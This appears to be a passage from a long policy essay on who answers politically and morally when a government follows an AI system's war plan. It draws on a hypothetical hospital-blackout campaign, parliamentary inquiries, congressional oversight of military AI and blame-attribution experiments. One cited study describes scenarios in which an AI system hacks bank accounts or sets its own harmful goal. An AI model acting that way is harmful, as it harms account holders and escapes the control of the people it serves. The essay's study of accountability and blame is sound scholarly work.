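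Trust in a machine can add to the problem by making people think someone else knows better. When the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian. Their captains did not object, because they assumed the Vincennes's advanced system gave its crew information the captains lacked.

A military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would extend this to autonomous weapons, with shares for their creators and for military and civilian superiors. This is useful as long as nobody treats blame as a fixed sum, with each person's share shrinking as more people are held responsible. If a staff officer, a general and a minister could each have found out about the generators with one telephone call, each is fully responsible for not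 making it, even though the other two also failed to call.

Putting all the blame on one person can be equally unfair. Danaher cites Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human user of an automated system takes the blame for faults that lie with its makers or owners. A minister could be that person if the supplier had hidden a serious flaw, and a junior planner is even easier to blame. Governments can reduce both dangers by deciding in advance who will answer for what.

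### The minister and Plan A

Hardly any of these positions would blame the minister simply because the ceasefire failed. Matthias would say nobody could check the system's reasoning. Simpson and Müller would excuse the failure if the system had been shown to meet a proper standard, and Danaher would be reluctant to blame anyone for choosing between two plans that were both expected to kill civilians. Those who emphasise the minister's control over the risk would ask why a three-in-ten chance of failure was worth taking, and the minister may have a good answer.

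They disagree about who is to blame for the hospital deaths. Sparrow would say that blaming the minister may be unfair and blaming nobody wrongs the patients, so the government should not have relied on such a system. Simpson and Müller would blame the minister if there was a feasible way to reduce the danger, and delaying the strikes on the grid for a day to check the generators seems to have been one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the minister had made sure that the system took patients into account and that somebody understood it. If the staff or the supplier had given false assurances, much of the blame would shift to them. Zeiser might doubt that the weighing of patients against peace was really the minister's, but could still blame the minister for accepting it unexamined. Schulzke would also blame the general and the system's creators.

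Those who blame the minister have the better case. The minister could have asked how long the generators would last without understanding the system, and a lawyer had just explained why it mattered. Danaher's argument does not help the minister either, because a choice is not tragic if a day's delay might have spared the patients. The machine's opacity is no excuse, though the minister deserves less blame than someone who knew the patients would die.

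By week four the disagreement hardly matters, because the minister knew that patients were dying and had the power to order a halt. Neither the knowledge nor the power depended on the machine, so if the minister let the strikes continue, that was the minister's own decision.

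## How ministers and heads of government are called to account

A parliament can remove a minister over a war plan that was lawful but bad, so it can judge parts of the example campaign that no court would, such as the failed ceasefire and the months of fighting that followed. But its members often judge along party lines, and they usually know much less about the plan than the minister does.

### What a parliament can demand

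In Britain and many countries with similar systems, a government that loses parliament's confidence falls. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, a minister also answers to parliament for what his or her department does. The minister must tell parliament what happened and explain why the department acted as it did. If something went wrong, the minister must put it right, perhaps with an apology, new rules, compensation or an inquiry. Resignation is the last resort and is much rarer than public discussion of the convention suggests. Ministers who resign usually do so because they misled parliament, behaved badly themselves or lost the support of the prime minister and the party.

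Ministers must answer for their departments' mistakes even when they did not know about them. In 1954 the British agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned after his officials mishandled the disposal of Crichel Down, farmland that the state had taken for a bombing range. In the debate the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister need not defend officials who did wrong without his knowledge, but "remains constitutionally responsible to Parliament for the fact that something has gone wrong". If ministers must answer for an official's error they knew nothing about, they can hardly refuse to answer for an AI system that their own department bought and relied on.

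Some ministers have tried to separate responsibility for policy from responsibility for operations. After prisoners escaped from two high-security English prisons in 1994 and 1995, the home secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed the head of the prison service and argued that he himself answered only for policy. A minister with an AI planner could likewise claim to have set the aim, a ceasefire, and left the rest to the experts and their software. That defence would not work for Plan A, because the minister approved it and deciding to black out a city is a policy decision.

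### What three wars cost the leaders

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, resigned three days later with two other Foreign Office ministers. The following January a committee under Lord Franks found that the government could not have foreseen the invasion and did not deserve blame for it. It did criticise the decision to withdraw HMS Endurance, the navy's patrol ship in the area, which Carrington had opposed. John Nott, the defence secretary behind the withdrawal, had also offered to resign, but Margaret Thatcher refused. So Carrington resigned although he was probably not the minister most at fault. His career recovered, and he became secretary general of NATO in 1984.

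The Dutch cabinet resigned over a massacre committed by Bosnian Serb forces. In July 1995 those forces took Srebrenica, a town that a Dutch battalion was protecting for the UN, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. In April 2002 NIOD, the Dutch institute for war documentation, published a long study of the massacre and criticised the government for sending lightly armed troops on an unclear and barely achievable mission. Prime Minister Wim Kok and his cabinet resigned six days later. Kok did not accept guilt for the murders, but said that he could visibly take responsibility towards the victims and survivors, whereas the international community was anonymous and could not.

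Kok's reasoning applies very well to a plan made by AI, because software is even less able than the international community to take responsibility. But Kok gave up little by resigning. He did so almost seven years after the massacre and a month before an election in which he was not seeking another term.

The Iraq Inquiry, under Sir John Chilcot, reported in July 2016, 13 years after Britain joined the American invasion. It found that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options and that its planning for the aftermath was wholly inadequate. It did not rule on whether the war was legal. In 2002 Tony Blair had written that intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The inquiry found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, and that the intelligence chiefs should have told Blair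 so.

By then Blair had been out of office for nine years. Voters had cut his majority in 2005 but re-elected him. In November 2016 the House of Commons voted by 439 to 70 against a motion for a committee to investigate whether he had misled it. The inquiry judged the strategy more thoroughly than any court could have, but it had no power to penalise anyone and reported too late for others to impose much of a penalty. The Falklands inquiry was far quicker, but Carrington had already resigned. In all three cases, timing and political need seem to have determined the consequences more than fault did.

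### "The system produced it"

No parliament has yet judged a war plan made by AI, but two have dealt with governments that let automated systems make or influence decisions about their own citizens.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would treat that person as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those on benefits, and demand money back. The person then had to prove the debt wrong, often with payslips from years before. A federal judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

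The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, and anyone could have found the fault by working through one example. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the royal commission on the scheme as documenting automated decisions that did harm at scale without adequate legal control. The commission, which reported in July 2023, also asked who had known that the method was unlawful. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed his colleagues to be misled. Officials had first advised that the scheme needed a new law, but according to the later papers it did not. The commission thought Morrison should have asked why the advice had changed. He rejected the finding.

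Stuart Robert, a later minister, said that cabinet solidarity had obliged him to defend the scheme in public despite his private doubts. The commission accepted that ministers must support cabinet decisions, but did not accept that this allows them to quote figures they know to be wrong. No minister resigned over Robodebt, and most of the formal sanctions fell on officials. Morrison became prime minister in 2018 and held the office until he lost the 2022 election.

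In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay whole years of benefits over small errors. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to select applications for checking. The model used the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. According to Amnesty International, the officials who checked an application did not learn why the model had flagged it.

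A parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020 and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month. His party came first in the March election, and he led the next government.

Neither the Australian nor the Dutch inquiry accepted the machine as a sufficient explanation. Both looked for the instruction that led to the output and for the people who had ignored complaints. Inquiries cannot be relied on to do the same after a war. The Australian and Dutch victims were mostly residents who could take their letters to a lawyer, a journalist or a member of parliament. The patients in the example live in an enemy city and have no vote, and the papers that would explain their deaths are secret.

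### What Congress can do instead

The US Congress cannot dismiss a defence secretary through a vote of no confidence. Cabinet members do not sit in Congress, and they normally stay in office as long as the President wants them.

Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must end hostilities after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer, unless Congress authorises them. The law also requires forces to leave if both chambers direct it by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports that administrations of both parties have considered this unconstitutional.

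In June 2026 both chambers of Congress passed a war powers resolution on Iran for the first time in the war, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). Murray, in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*, writes that Trump ignored it. On 19 November the Senate rejected another by 51 to 48. Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* counts this as the 21st war powers vote since the war began. Even a measure with the force of law would face a veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override. Congress can more easily withhold money, which Murray reports Democrats are considering. But none of these votes requires anyone to explain the strategy. Even if Congress had authorised the war, it would not learn from the War Powers Resolution where the plan came from.

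Congressional oversight comes closer to a parliament's demand for an explanation. In March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Pete Hegseth about the strike on the school in Minab. Their questions, quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), included whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Lyngaas reports that Hegseth later told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That statement is about who makes the final decision, and it would be true even if nobody had verified the target.

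Congress also relies on the Pentagon's inspector general, whose review in May found that the department had let its system for reducing civilian harm deteriorate. A senior steering committee had stopped meeting, and funding for a data platform had ended, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told lawmakers that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting. Two Democrats, Representative Jason Crow and Senator Elizabeth Warren, pressed Hegseth about the review in a letter suggesting that the department may have broken federal law by defunding the work. As the minority party, Democrats generally cannot issue subpoenas to compel testimony or obtain documents, but they will gain that power in January 2027.

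Congress can remove a cabinet member only by impeachment. The House brings charges by a simple majority, and the Senate needs two-thirds of the members present to convict. The Constitution limits the grounds to treason, bribery or "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". In the 1787 debate on the clause, George Mason proposed adding "maladministration". James Madison objected that such a vague word would let the Senate remove presidents at will, and Mason substituted the present wording. The framers therefore considered and rejected removal for bad government alone, although only the judgement of its members now stops the House from interpreting the wording more broadly. A president who lost a war by following a poor plan would have a good argument that the failure is a matter for voters.

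### The House vote on Pete Hegseth

On 9 November 2026 Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, introduced eight articles of impeachment accusing Hegseth of waging war on Iran without authorisation and ignoring laws meant to limit civilian casualties. Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026) also lists a charge of unlawfully killing more than 240 people in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* reports that the articles also covered his attempt to punish a senator over a video urging troops to resist unlawful orders. The resolution linked cuts in civilian-harm staff to the deaths at Minab. None of the charges in these accounts concerns the use of AI.

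The next day the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee, without voting on impeachment itself. Massie was the only Republican to vote against the referral. According to Shorman's *US House GOP blocks effort to impeach Hegseth*, the referral in effect ends the matter until the new Congress meets in January.

Eleven Democrats and seven Republicans were absent. If the absent Democrats alone had attended and voted with their party, the referral would have failed 215 to 211. With full attendance, it would have passed 218 to 215. The absences therefore do not show that a majority wanted to impeach him.

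The vote is very weak evidence of whether the charges are true, because members heard no witnesses and made no findings. Hegseth called the charges "policy disagreements". Madison's argument would support that objection if the charges concerned only a poor strategy, but ordering unlawful killings would be much more than a disagreement. Somebody would have to examine the evidence to know which description is right.

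The midterm elections on 3 November were a clearer defeat for the administration, but the reasons for it are harder to identify. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House. WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran* cites a poll in which about six in ten voters said that military action against Iran had been the wrong decision. Voters were also angry about fuel prices, which the war had raised, so the result doesn't show whether they objected to the war's aims, conduct or cost. Voters can also punish a party more readily than a particular official. In Maine they defeated Senator Susan Collins, who had repeatedly voted to end the war, while Hegseth was not on any ballot.

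BTPM's *Kennedy sees potential for second Hegseth impeachment attempt* (2026) reports that Representative Tim Kennedy thinks Democrats could try again to impeach Hegseth even before the new Congress meets on 3 January, and Hakeem Jeffries, the probable next speaker, has called himself a "hard yes" on impeachment. With their new majority, Democrats could impeach Hegseth without Republican help, but they would need at least 11 Republican senators to convict him if every senator attended. Frank Bowman, a law professor quoted in Fakti.bg's *Impeachment?*, suggests that Congress could remove cabinet members as a warning to the rest of an administration, but thinks impeachment has lost much of its significance for the public.

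The President could end the matter by dismissing Hegseth. The Washington Post reported on 2 December that Trump had asked officials about possible replacements. The next day, Trump called the report false and said he was satisfied with Hegseth (Cook, 2026, *Trump slams report he wants to replace Pete Hegseth*).

### Secrecy joined to opacity

Legislators who want to question an AI-made war plan face two obstacles, which Ashley Deeks describes in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies already work largely out of public sight, which is the outer box. The AI system is a second box inside it, because even officials with full access may not understand how the system reached its output.

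The usual remedies for secrecy and opaque software fail when the two occur together. Democracies oversee secret work by giving access to a few trusted people, such as members of an intelligence committee or an inspector general, and they check opaque software by letting many outsiders test it to find its faults. But a member of parliament with clearance probably can't test a model, and most researchers who could test it don't have clearance. In the example, a legislator who read the entire secret file would find that the staff could not explain the blackout either.

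Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that a conventional plan passes through many planners with different expertise, who check one another. A legislator can summon any of them. Software may consider the same factors as these planners, but legislators then have fewer people to question.

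Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework law for the riskiest uses of AI in national security, drawing on the law for covert action, which requires the president's personal approval and notice to Congress. She also sees a role for pressure from technology companies and allied governments. Her diagnosis is convincing, but the model's opacity is less of an obstacle to politicians than to a court trying to reconstruct an error. Politicians can ask who set the aims, who tested the system and what the lawyers said, and officials can answer without knowing how the model reached its output.

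### Who may hear about an operation while it runs

Politicians can ask such questions in time to matter only if somebody outside the government knows about the operation. In an October 2026 comparison, Malik and colleagues examined the laws governing six oversight bodies to see whether each could lawfully receive a report on a particular operation that was under way or about to start.

| Body | Right to secret material | Particular current operations |
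|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes | Yes for covert action, but military operations follow other rules |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Only if the committee and the prime minister agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| Australia's intelligence and security committee | Yes | No, and the law excludes past and planned operations too |
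| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | No, and the law also withholds the government's instructions for them |
| Germany's parliamentary control panel | The government must inform it but may refuse | Its remit does not include the armed forces' cyber units |
| India's standing committee on defence | No | No |

At most one of the six qualifies. Several bodies have good access to secrets, but the laws that grant it also keep them away from current operations. Malik and colleagues explain this as a bargain in which governments accepted scrutiny on condition that nobody would second-guess an operation in progress. The British rule is especially awkward because it lets the prime minister veto scrutiny of their own government.

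American law also sets very different reporting rules for similar dangers. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 48 hours about certain sensitive operations, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person, but it covers offensive cyber operations in a quarterly briefing.

Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a committee with access to secret information within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous offensive system that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that the government had established who was in command and had assessed proportionality, and would describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects. Committee members could question the people who did the review in closed session, because it is harder to sustain a false account under questioning than to write a false summary. The committee would publish a redacted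 finding. The minister could postpone the committee's full review while the operation ran, but would have to give reasons and allow the review afterwards. Canadian law already has a similar rule on postponement.

Governments will object that this endangers secrets. Malik and colleagues reply that the notice would contain conclusions, not the underlying evidence. They exclude defensive systems to answer the fear that the duty would discourage them. A more serious problem is that if the duty begins only when a government completes an internal finding about command, the government can avoid it by never making the finding. They would therefore make the authorisation itself trigger the duty. They also admit that legislators tend to wait for complaints rather than carry out costly inspections, and that nobody has tested whether a dated notice would change this.

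Secret briefings can also compromise the legislators who receive them. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt unable to evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which he was not allowed to do. He kept a copy of the letter but could tell nobody, and the administration could later say that it had briefed Congress. A committee briefed on an AI-made war plan needs its own technical staff with security clearance, or the briefing may protect the government more than the public.

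The proposal concerns cyber weapons that act without a person approving each attack, so it would not cover Plan A. It could have helped if it were extended to delegated strategies. A committee would have learned in the first week that the plan would cut a city's power and that danger to hospitals was a foreseeable effect. A member might well have asked about generators before the reports of deaths arrived in week three.

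### Questions and bills before Congress

In November Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, urged legislators to question defence officials about how they use AI in targeting and what protects civilians. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) raises questions that Congress could put to them. How much time, information and independence does an operator need for approval to be a real safeguard? Can a person who validates hundreds of recommendations in a hurry judge any of them? Does a person who approves only the final output, without looking at the data and assumptions behind it, control anything? Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified in September, would also ask how a system behaves when it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

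These questions concern targeting. For a campaign plan, Congress would also need to ask about the aims, the dropped options and the system's earlier forecasts.

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Certification and testing of autonomous weapons |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | A designated commander who answers for each engagement or class of engagements |
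| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans on AI in nuclear launch decisions, on some domestic surveillance and on lethal force without human judgement |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Documentation and audits for high-consequence uses |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Human control through design and testing, and retention of targeting records |
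| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills and performance of its users |

Schiff's bill goes furthest towards naming someone in advance, but only for individual engagements. A colonel could answer for each strike in a nine-month campaign while the bill leaves out the minister who approved the whole campaign. Gillibrand's bill would have the Pentagon notify Congress of certain high-consequence capabilities, with delays for secrecy. Congress would learn that a planning system existed, but not that a president had adopted its plan.

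If any of these measures became law, it would most likely be through the yearly defence authorisation bill. The Senate's version would require systems that let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also set up a repository of failures and ban the same uses as Slotkin's bill, but without her waiver. The House version comes closest to covering strategy. It would have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to AI that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including systems "used for operational planning". Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change".

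Just Security shows that none of the bills requires a review after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm, or deals with the pace of operations. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes suspending a system from comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, until an independent review takes place. Under such a rule, the strikes on the grid might have stopped in week three instead of week five. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text, which they usually pass in December or January. In late October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in that text.

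### What the prime minister could truthfully say

In the example, the prime minister tells parliament that Plan A is the best plan available. Members would assume that somebody had looked for a better one. If nobody had asked for a version that kept the hospitals' power on, the prime minister could truthfully say only that the system had scored Plan A above the one alternative.

The prime minister could truthfully say that the system estimates a 70% chance, but could say that the plan has a 70% chance only with evidence that the system is well calibrated. Leaving out that uncertainty would repeat the mistake behind Blair's "beyond doubt". The prime minister also could not claim that the armed forces understood every part of the plan, or that the lawyers had raised no concern.

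The need for secrecy justifies withholding some facts from parliament. An enemy that learned of the 60-day forecast would know how long it had to hold out, so that figure belongs in a closed session. The blackout needs to be secret only until the first strike, because the enemy finds out about it when the lights go out. From the next morning the prime minister could tell parliament that an AI system had proposed the plan, that ministers had approved it, that it might well fail, and that a lawyer had warned of danger to hospitals. Members would then ask what the government was doing about the hospitals. A prime minister who expected that question would have had a strong reason to get the hospitals' generators checked before the strike.

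British rules require ministers to correct an inadvertent error at the earliest opportunity. The prime minister would have had to return to parliament on learning of the hospital deaths, and again when the 60 days passed without a ceasefire. On both occasions the prime minister could truthfully say that the government chose the plan because the system recommended it, but that would not explain why the strikes continued into week five. Making amends for the continued strikes would require at least an independent inquiry and an offer of compensation.

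Parliament could reasonably ask the defence minister to resign over the hospitals, because the minister, like Morrison, had a warning sign and failed to ask the obvious question. The case for a resignation over the failed ceasefire is weaker, since a plan with a 70% chance of success often fails, though Carrington resigned over less. Whether the prime minister should resign depends on whether they knew of the legal adviser's warning, which the example leaves open. If they had never heard of it, they made an incomplete statement and owed parliament a correction. If they knew and left it out to reassure members, they misled parliament and should resign, even if no patient had died.

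## Whom people blame when a leader followed AI advice

In experiments, people mostly judge an official who followed bad advice from a machine as harshly as one who followed bad advice from a person. A minister facing calls to resign over Plan A therefore has little reason to expect voters to be more forgiving because an advanced system recommended it. People do blame a user considerably less if the machine itself chose the harmful act, which may give leaders a reason to supervise their systems less closely.

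No published experiment appears to have tested whom people blame when a minister or head of government adopts a war strategy that an AI system proposed, so the evidence is indirect. The closest experiments concern judges, drone operators and a fictional general.

### Officials who take a machine's advice

The legal scholar Harry Surden explains why an official might feel safer agreeing with software. If a judge releases a defendant whom the software rated dangerous, and the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score that the judge ignored. A judge who follows the score can cite it in their defence. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the public assigns blame this way.

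Their first study used two representative samples totaling 2,765 Americans. Each participant read about a judge who put a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then had another drunken accident and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the others, the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed a recommendation of probation or rejected a recommendation of prison. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

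Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale. Rejecting the algorithm added about 6%. These effects are small. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 across the versions, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Whether the advice came from software or from the probation officer made no significant difference. Participants also blamed an algorithm that had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. The advice did not affect whether they would vote for the judge.

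A second study, with 1,423 people, found no significant difference among judges who followed the algorithm, rejected it or had no advice. Together, the two studies suggest that the algorithm hardly mattered, not that it made things worse for the judge.

The averages may hide some disagreement. When the judge rejected the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most gave about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. When the judge followed it, some participants blamed the judge more because they thought the judge had given up a decision that was the judge's to make. One said of judges that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues warn that this second result isn't very robust. The belief that the judge had given up the decision explains about two-thirds of an effect that was itself too small to be significant.

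### Punishing people who followed bad advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let people punish with real money, because blaming somebody in a survey costs nothing. Decision-makers could keep 100 points and give a charity nothing, or keep 60 and give it 40. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by a person, that urged either the selfish or the generous choice. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what the decision-makers had chosen and what kind of advice they had received. Each of these evaluators had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

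Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. The table gives the averages for selfish choices made with advice.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Be generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Following selfish advice reduced the decision-maker's punishment by about a fifth, with no significant difference between an AI adviser and a human one. Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser (35.7 on average) than to a human one (37.8), but the difference was too small to show up in the punishment. Evaluators could not punish the adviser, which may have led them to concentrate on the decision-maker.

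Leib and colleagues found that following advice protected people somewhat from blame, but Ozer and colleagues found no such protection. This may be because the people in Leib's study knowingly took money that could have gone to charity, while the judge in Ozer's study misjudged a defendant. Bad advice can make a selfish person look less selfish, but the judge had no bad motive to excuse. If that is right, advice would help a minister more against a charge of callousness than one of incompetence.

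The bottom row of the table matters more for Plan A, because the minister followed a system that recommended the blackout and did not act on a lawyer's warning about the hospitals. Ignoring good advice increased the punishment by about 13%, averaged over both kinds of adviser. Newspapers would surely lead with the lawyer's warning, but nobody in these experiments received conflicting advice from a machine and a person, so it is unclear which advice would affect the public's judgment more.

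### Letting the machine choose the harmful act

People can shift blame by delegating a decision to someone else. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher had one player either split money among four people or leave the choice to a second player. The unfair split favoured these two players over the other two. When the second player chose it, the losers mainly punished that player and largely spared the one who had delegated. An official who takes advice, unlike the player who delegated, still makes the decision.

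Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found a similar effect with machines in three survey experiments with a representative US sample. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone's operator less the more autonomous the drone was. The study of judges, which two of the same researchers worked on, found no such shift. The results are compatible because the judge still made the decision, whereas the operator of an autonomous drone does not.

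In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 British and American participants each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. The stories differed in how much the user had decided. Participants rated the blame of the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
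|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Money, with the means left to the AI | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither, because the AI set its own goal | 49.4 | 73.2 |

A user who set only the goal received 37 points less blame than one who also specified the crime, by far the largest reduction in any of these experiments. But even a user who had asked for neither the money nor the hacking received nearly half the maximum blame.

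Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the person as the main cause, even when the AI had told the person exactly what to do. Of their stories, this is the closest to the example campaign, where a machine proposed the blackout and people carried it out. The minister knew that the blackout was in the plan and ordered it, though others did the bombing.

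Blame can shift from an operator to the commander rather than to the machine. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, ran an experiment based on an example from Sparrow with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the scenario, a general sends either a human pilot or an AI pilot to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants held the general more responsible if the pilot was an AI (d = 0.65, a medium to large effect), and the difference was similar in all three countries. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one (d = 0.89), though on average they still rated it above the middle of the scale. The combined responsibility they assigned to the general and the pilot hardly changed.

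A general who sends a machine instead of a human pilot cannot point to another person who chose to commit the crime. Even so, participants held the general who sent the AI less responsible than they held the human pilot in the other version. However, Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than to people. The evidence is therefore divided on whether a machine protects a superior from blame better than a human subordinate would.

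### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control. This protects the automated system and the company that made it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The idea partly fits a well-known case from 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had reportedly been watching a television programme on a phone, so at least some of the blame was fair.

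The best experimental support comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as the loss of a business's data. In each of two cases, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

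Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed a check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When dividing the fault without the AI, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The AI's share could have gone to the company that made it, but the company's share fell.

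Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage and measure it in two ways. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with a noticeably larger share of the blame. That figure exaggerates the effect, because the remaining shares must add up to 100% and so tend to rise once the AI is removed. By a stricter measure, which counts only increases beyond this automatic rescaling, blame leaked in 27% of the answers. Leakage to the user supports Elish's idea, but leakage to the victim does not, because a victim is not an operator.

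Zwald and colleagues found that participants blamed the operator less as the operator's control declined, which counts against a simple version of the moral crumple zone idea. People seem willing to make allowances when they know how little control someone had. An operator is at greater risk of blame when the public doesn't know this, or when superiors and suppliers have reasons to hide it. The moral crumple zone may therefore describe how institutions behave after a failure better than it describes how people judge a clear account of one. After Robodebt, for example, most formal sanctions fell on officials rather than ministers, although the officials who ran or defended the scheme were not powerless.

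In the example campaign, the staff officer who operated the planning system is the obvious person to blame. The defence minister could also take the blame in place of the prime minister, because the minister signed the plan and is much easier to replace.

### Wars, parties and heads of government

Every participant in these experiments learned within a few minutes who had decided what, and how the harm followed. The public would learn about Plan A in pieces over several months, largely from a government with an interest in how events were presented. People would also be thinking about other things, such as their own army's losses, the price of fuel and whether the enemy deserved what it got. Unlike the judge in a short story, a leader could also give interviews and blame the opposition.

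Ozer and colleagues found that people who identified strongly with the Republican Party blamed a judge with advice slightly more, whether or not the judge followed it, although the judge also had no party. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel reason in *Ad Machina* that people in a polarised country will prefer a politician from their own party to an AI system, but will be readier to hand decisions to AI when the other party is in power. If so, prime ministers who say that the system chose the plan may damage their own standing most among loyal supporters, who wanted the prime minister to choose. That is a guess, because the survey measured support for delegation, not blame after a disaster.

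The samples are also narrow. Most participants were American, and the others lived in a few rich democracies. None of the studies included people in the position of the patients' families. Opinions about AI may have changed since Ozer and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

Above all, people can blame a leader without removing them from office. Mark Rutte, for example, went on to lead the next Dutch government after the childcare benefits affair. Even if participants in an experiment blame a leader fully, that doesn't show whether the leader will face consequences.

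### What a leader can expect

A leader who adopts an AI's plan mainly for political cover is probably making a poor choice. In the two experiments that directly compared software with human advisers, software protected the decision-maker from blame no better than a human adviser did, and leaders can already get human advice from a general staff. The leader also risks appearing to have handed the job to a machine.

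Overruling the system carries less risk of blame than Surden's argument implies. Participants blamed a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice no more than one who followed it, except for those who trusted experts most. A minister who drops the blackout because of a lawyer's warning, and then fails to get a ceasefire, also has a reason anyone can understand.

A leader might deflect more blame by blaming the supplier than by blaming the software. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story, participants saw the developer as an important cause and gave the user a smaller causal role, while the AI's role did not shrink. Suppliers will resist being blamed, as Palantir did after Minab.

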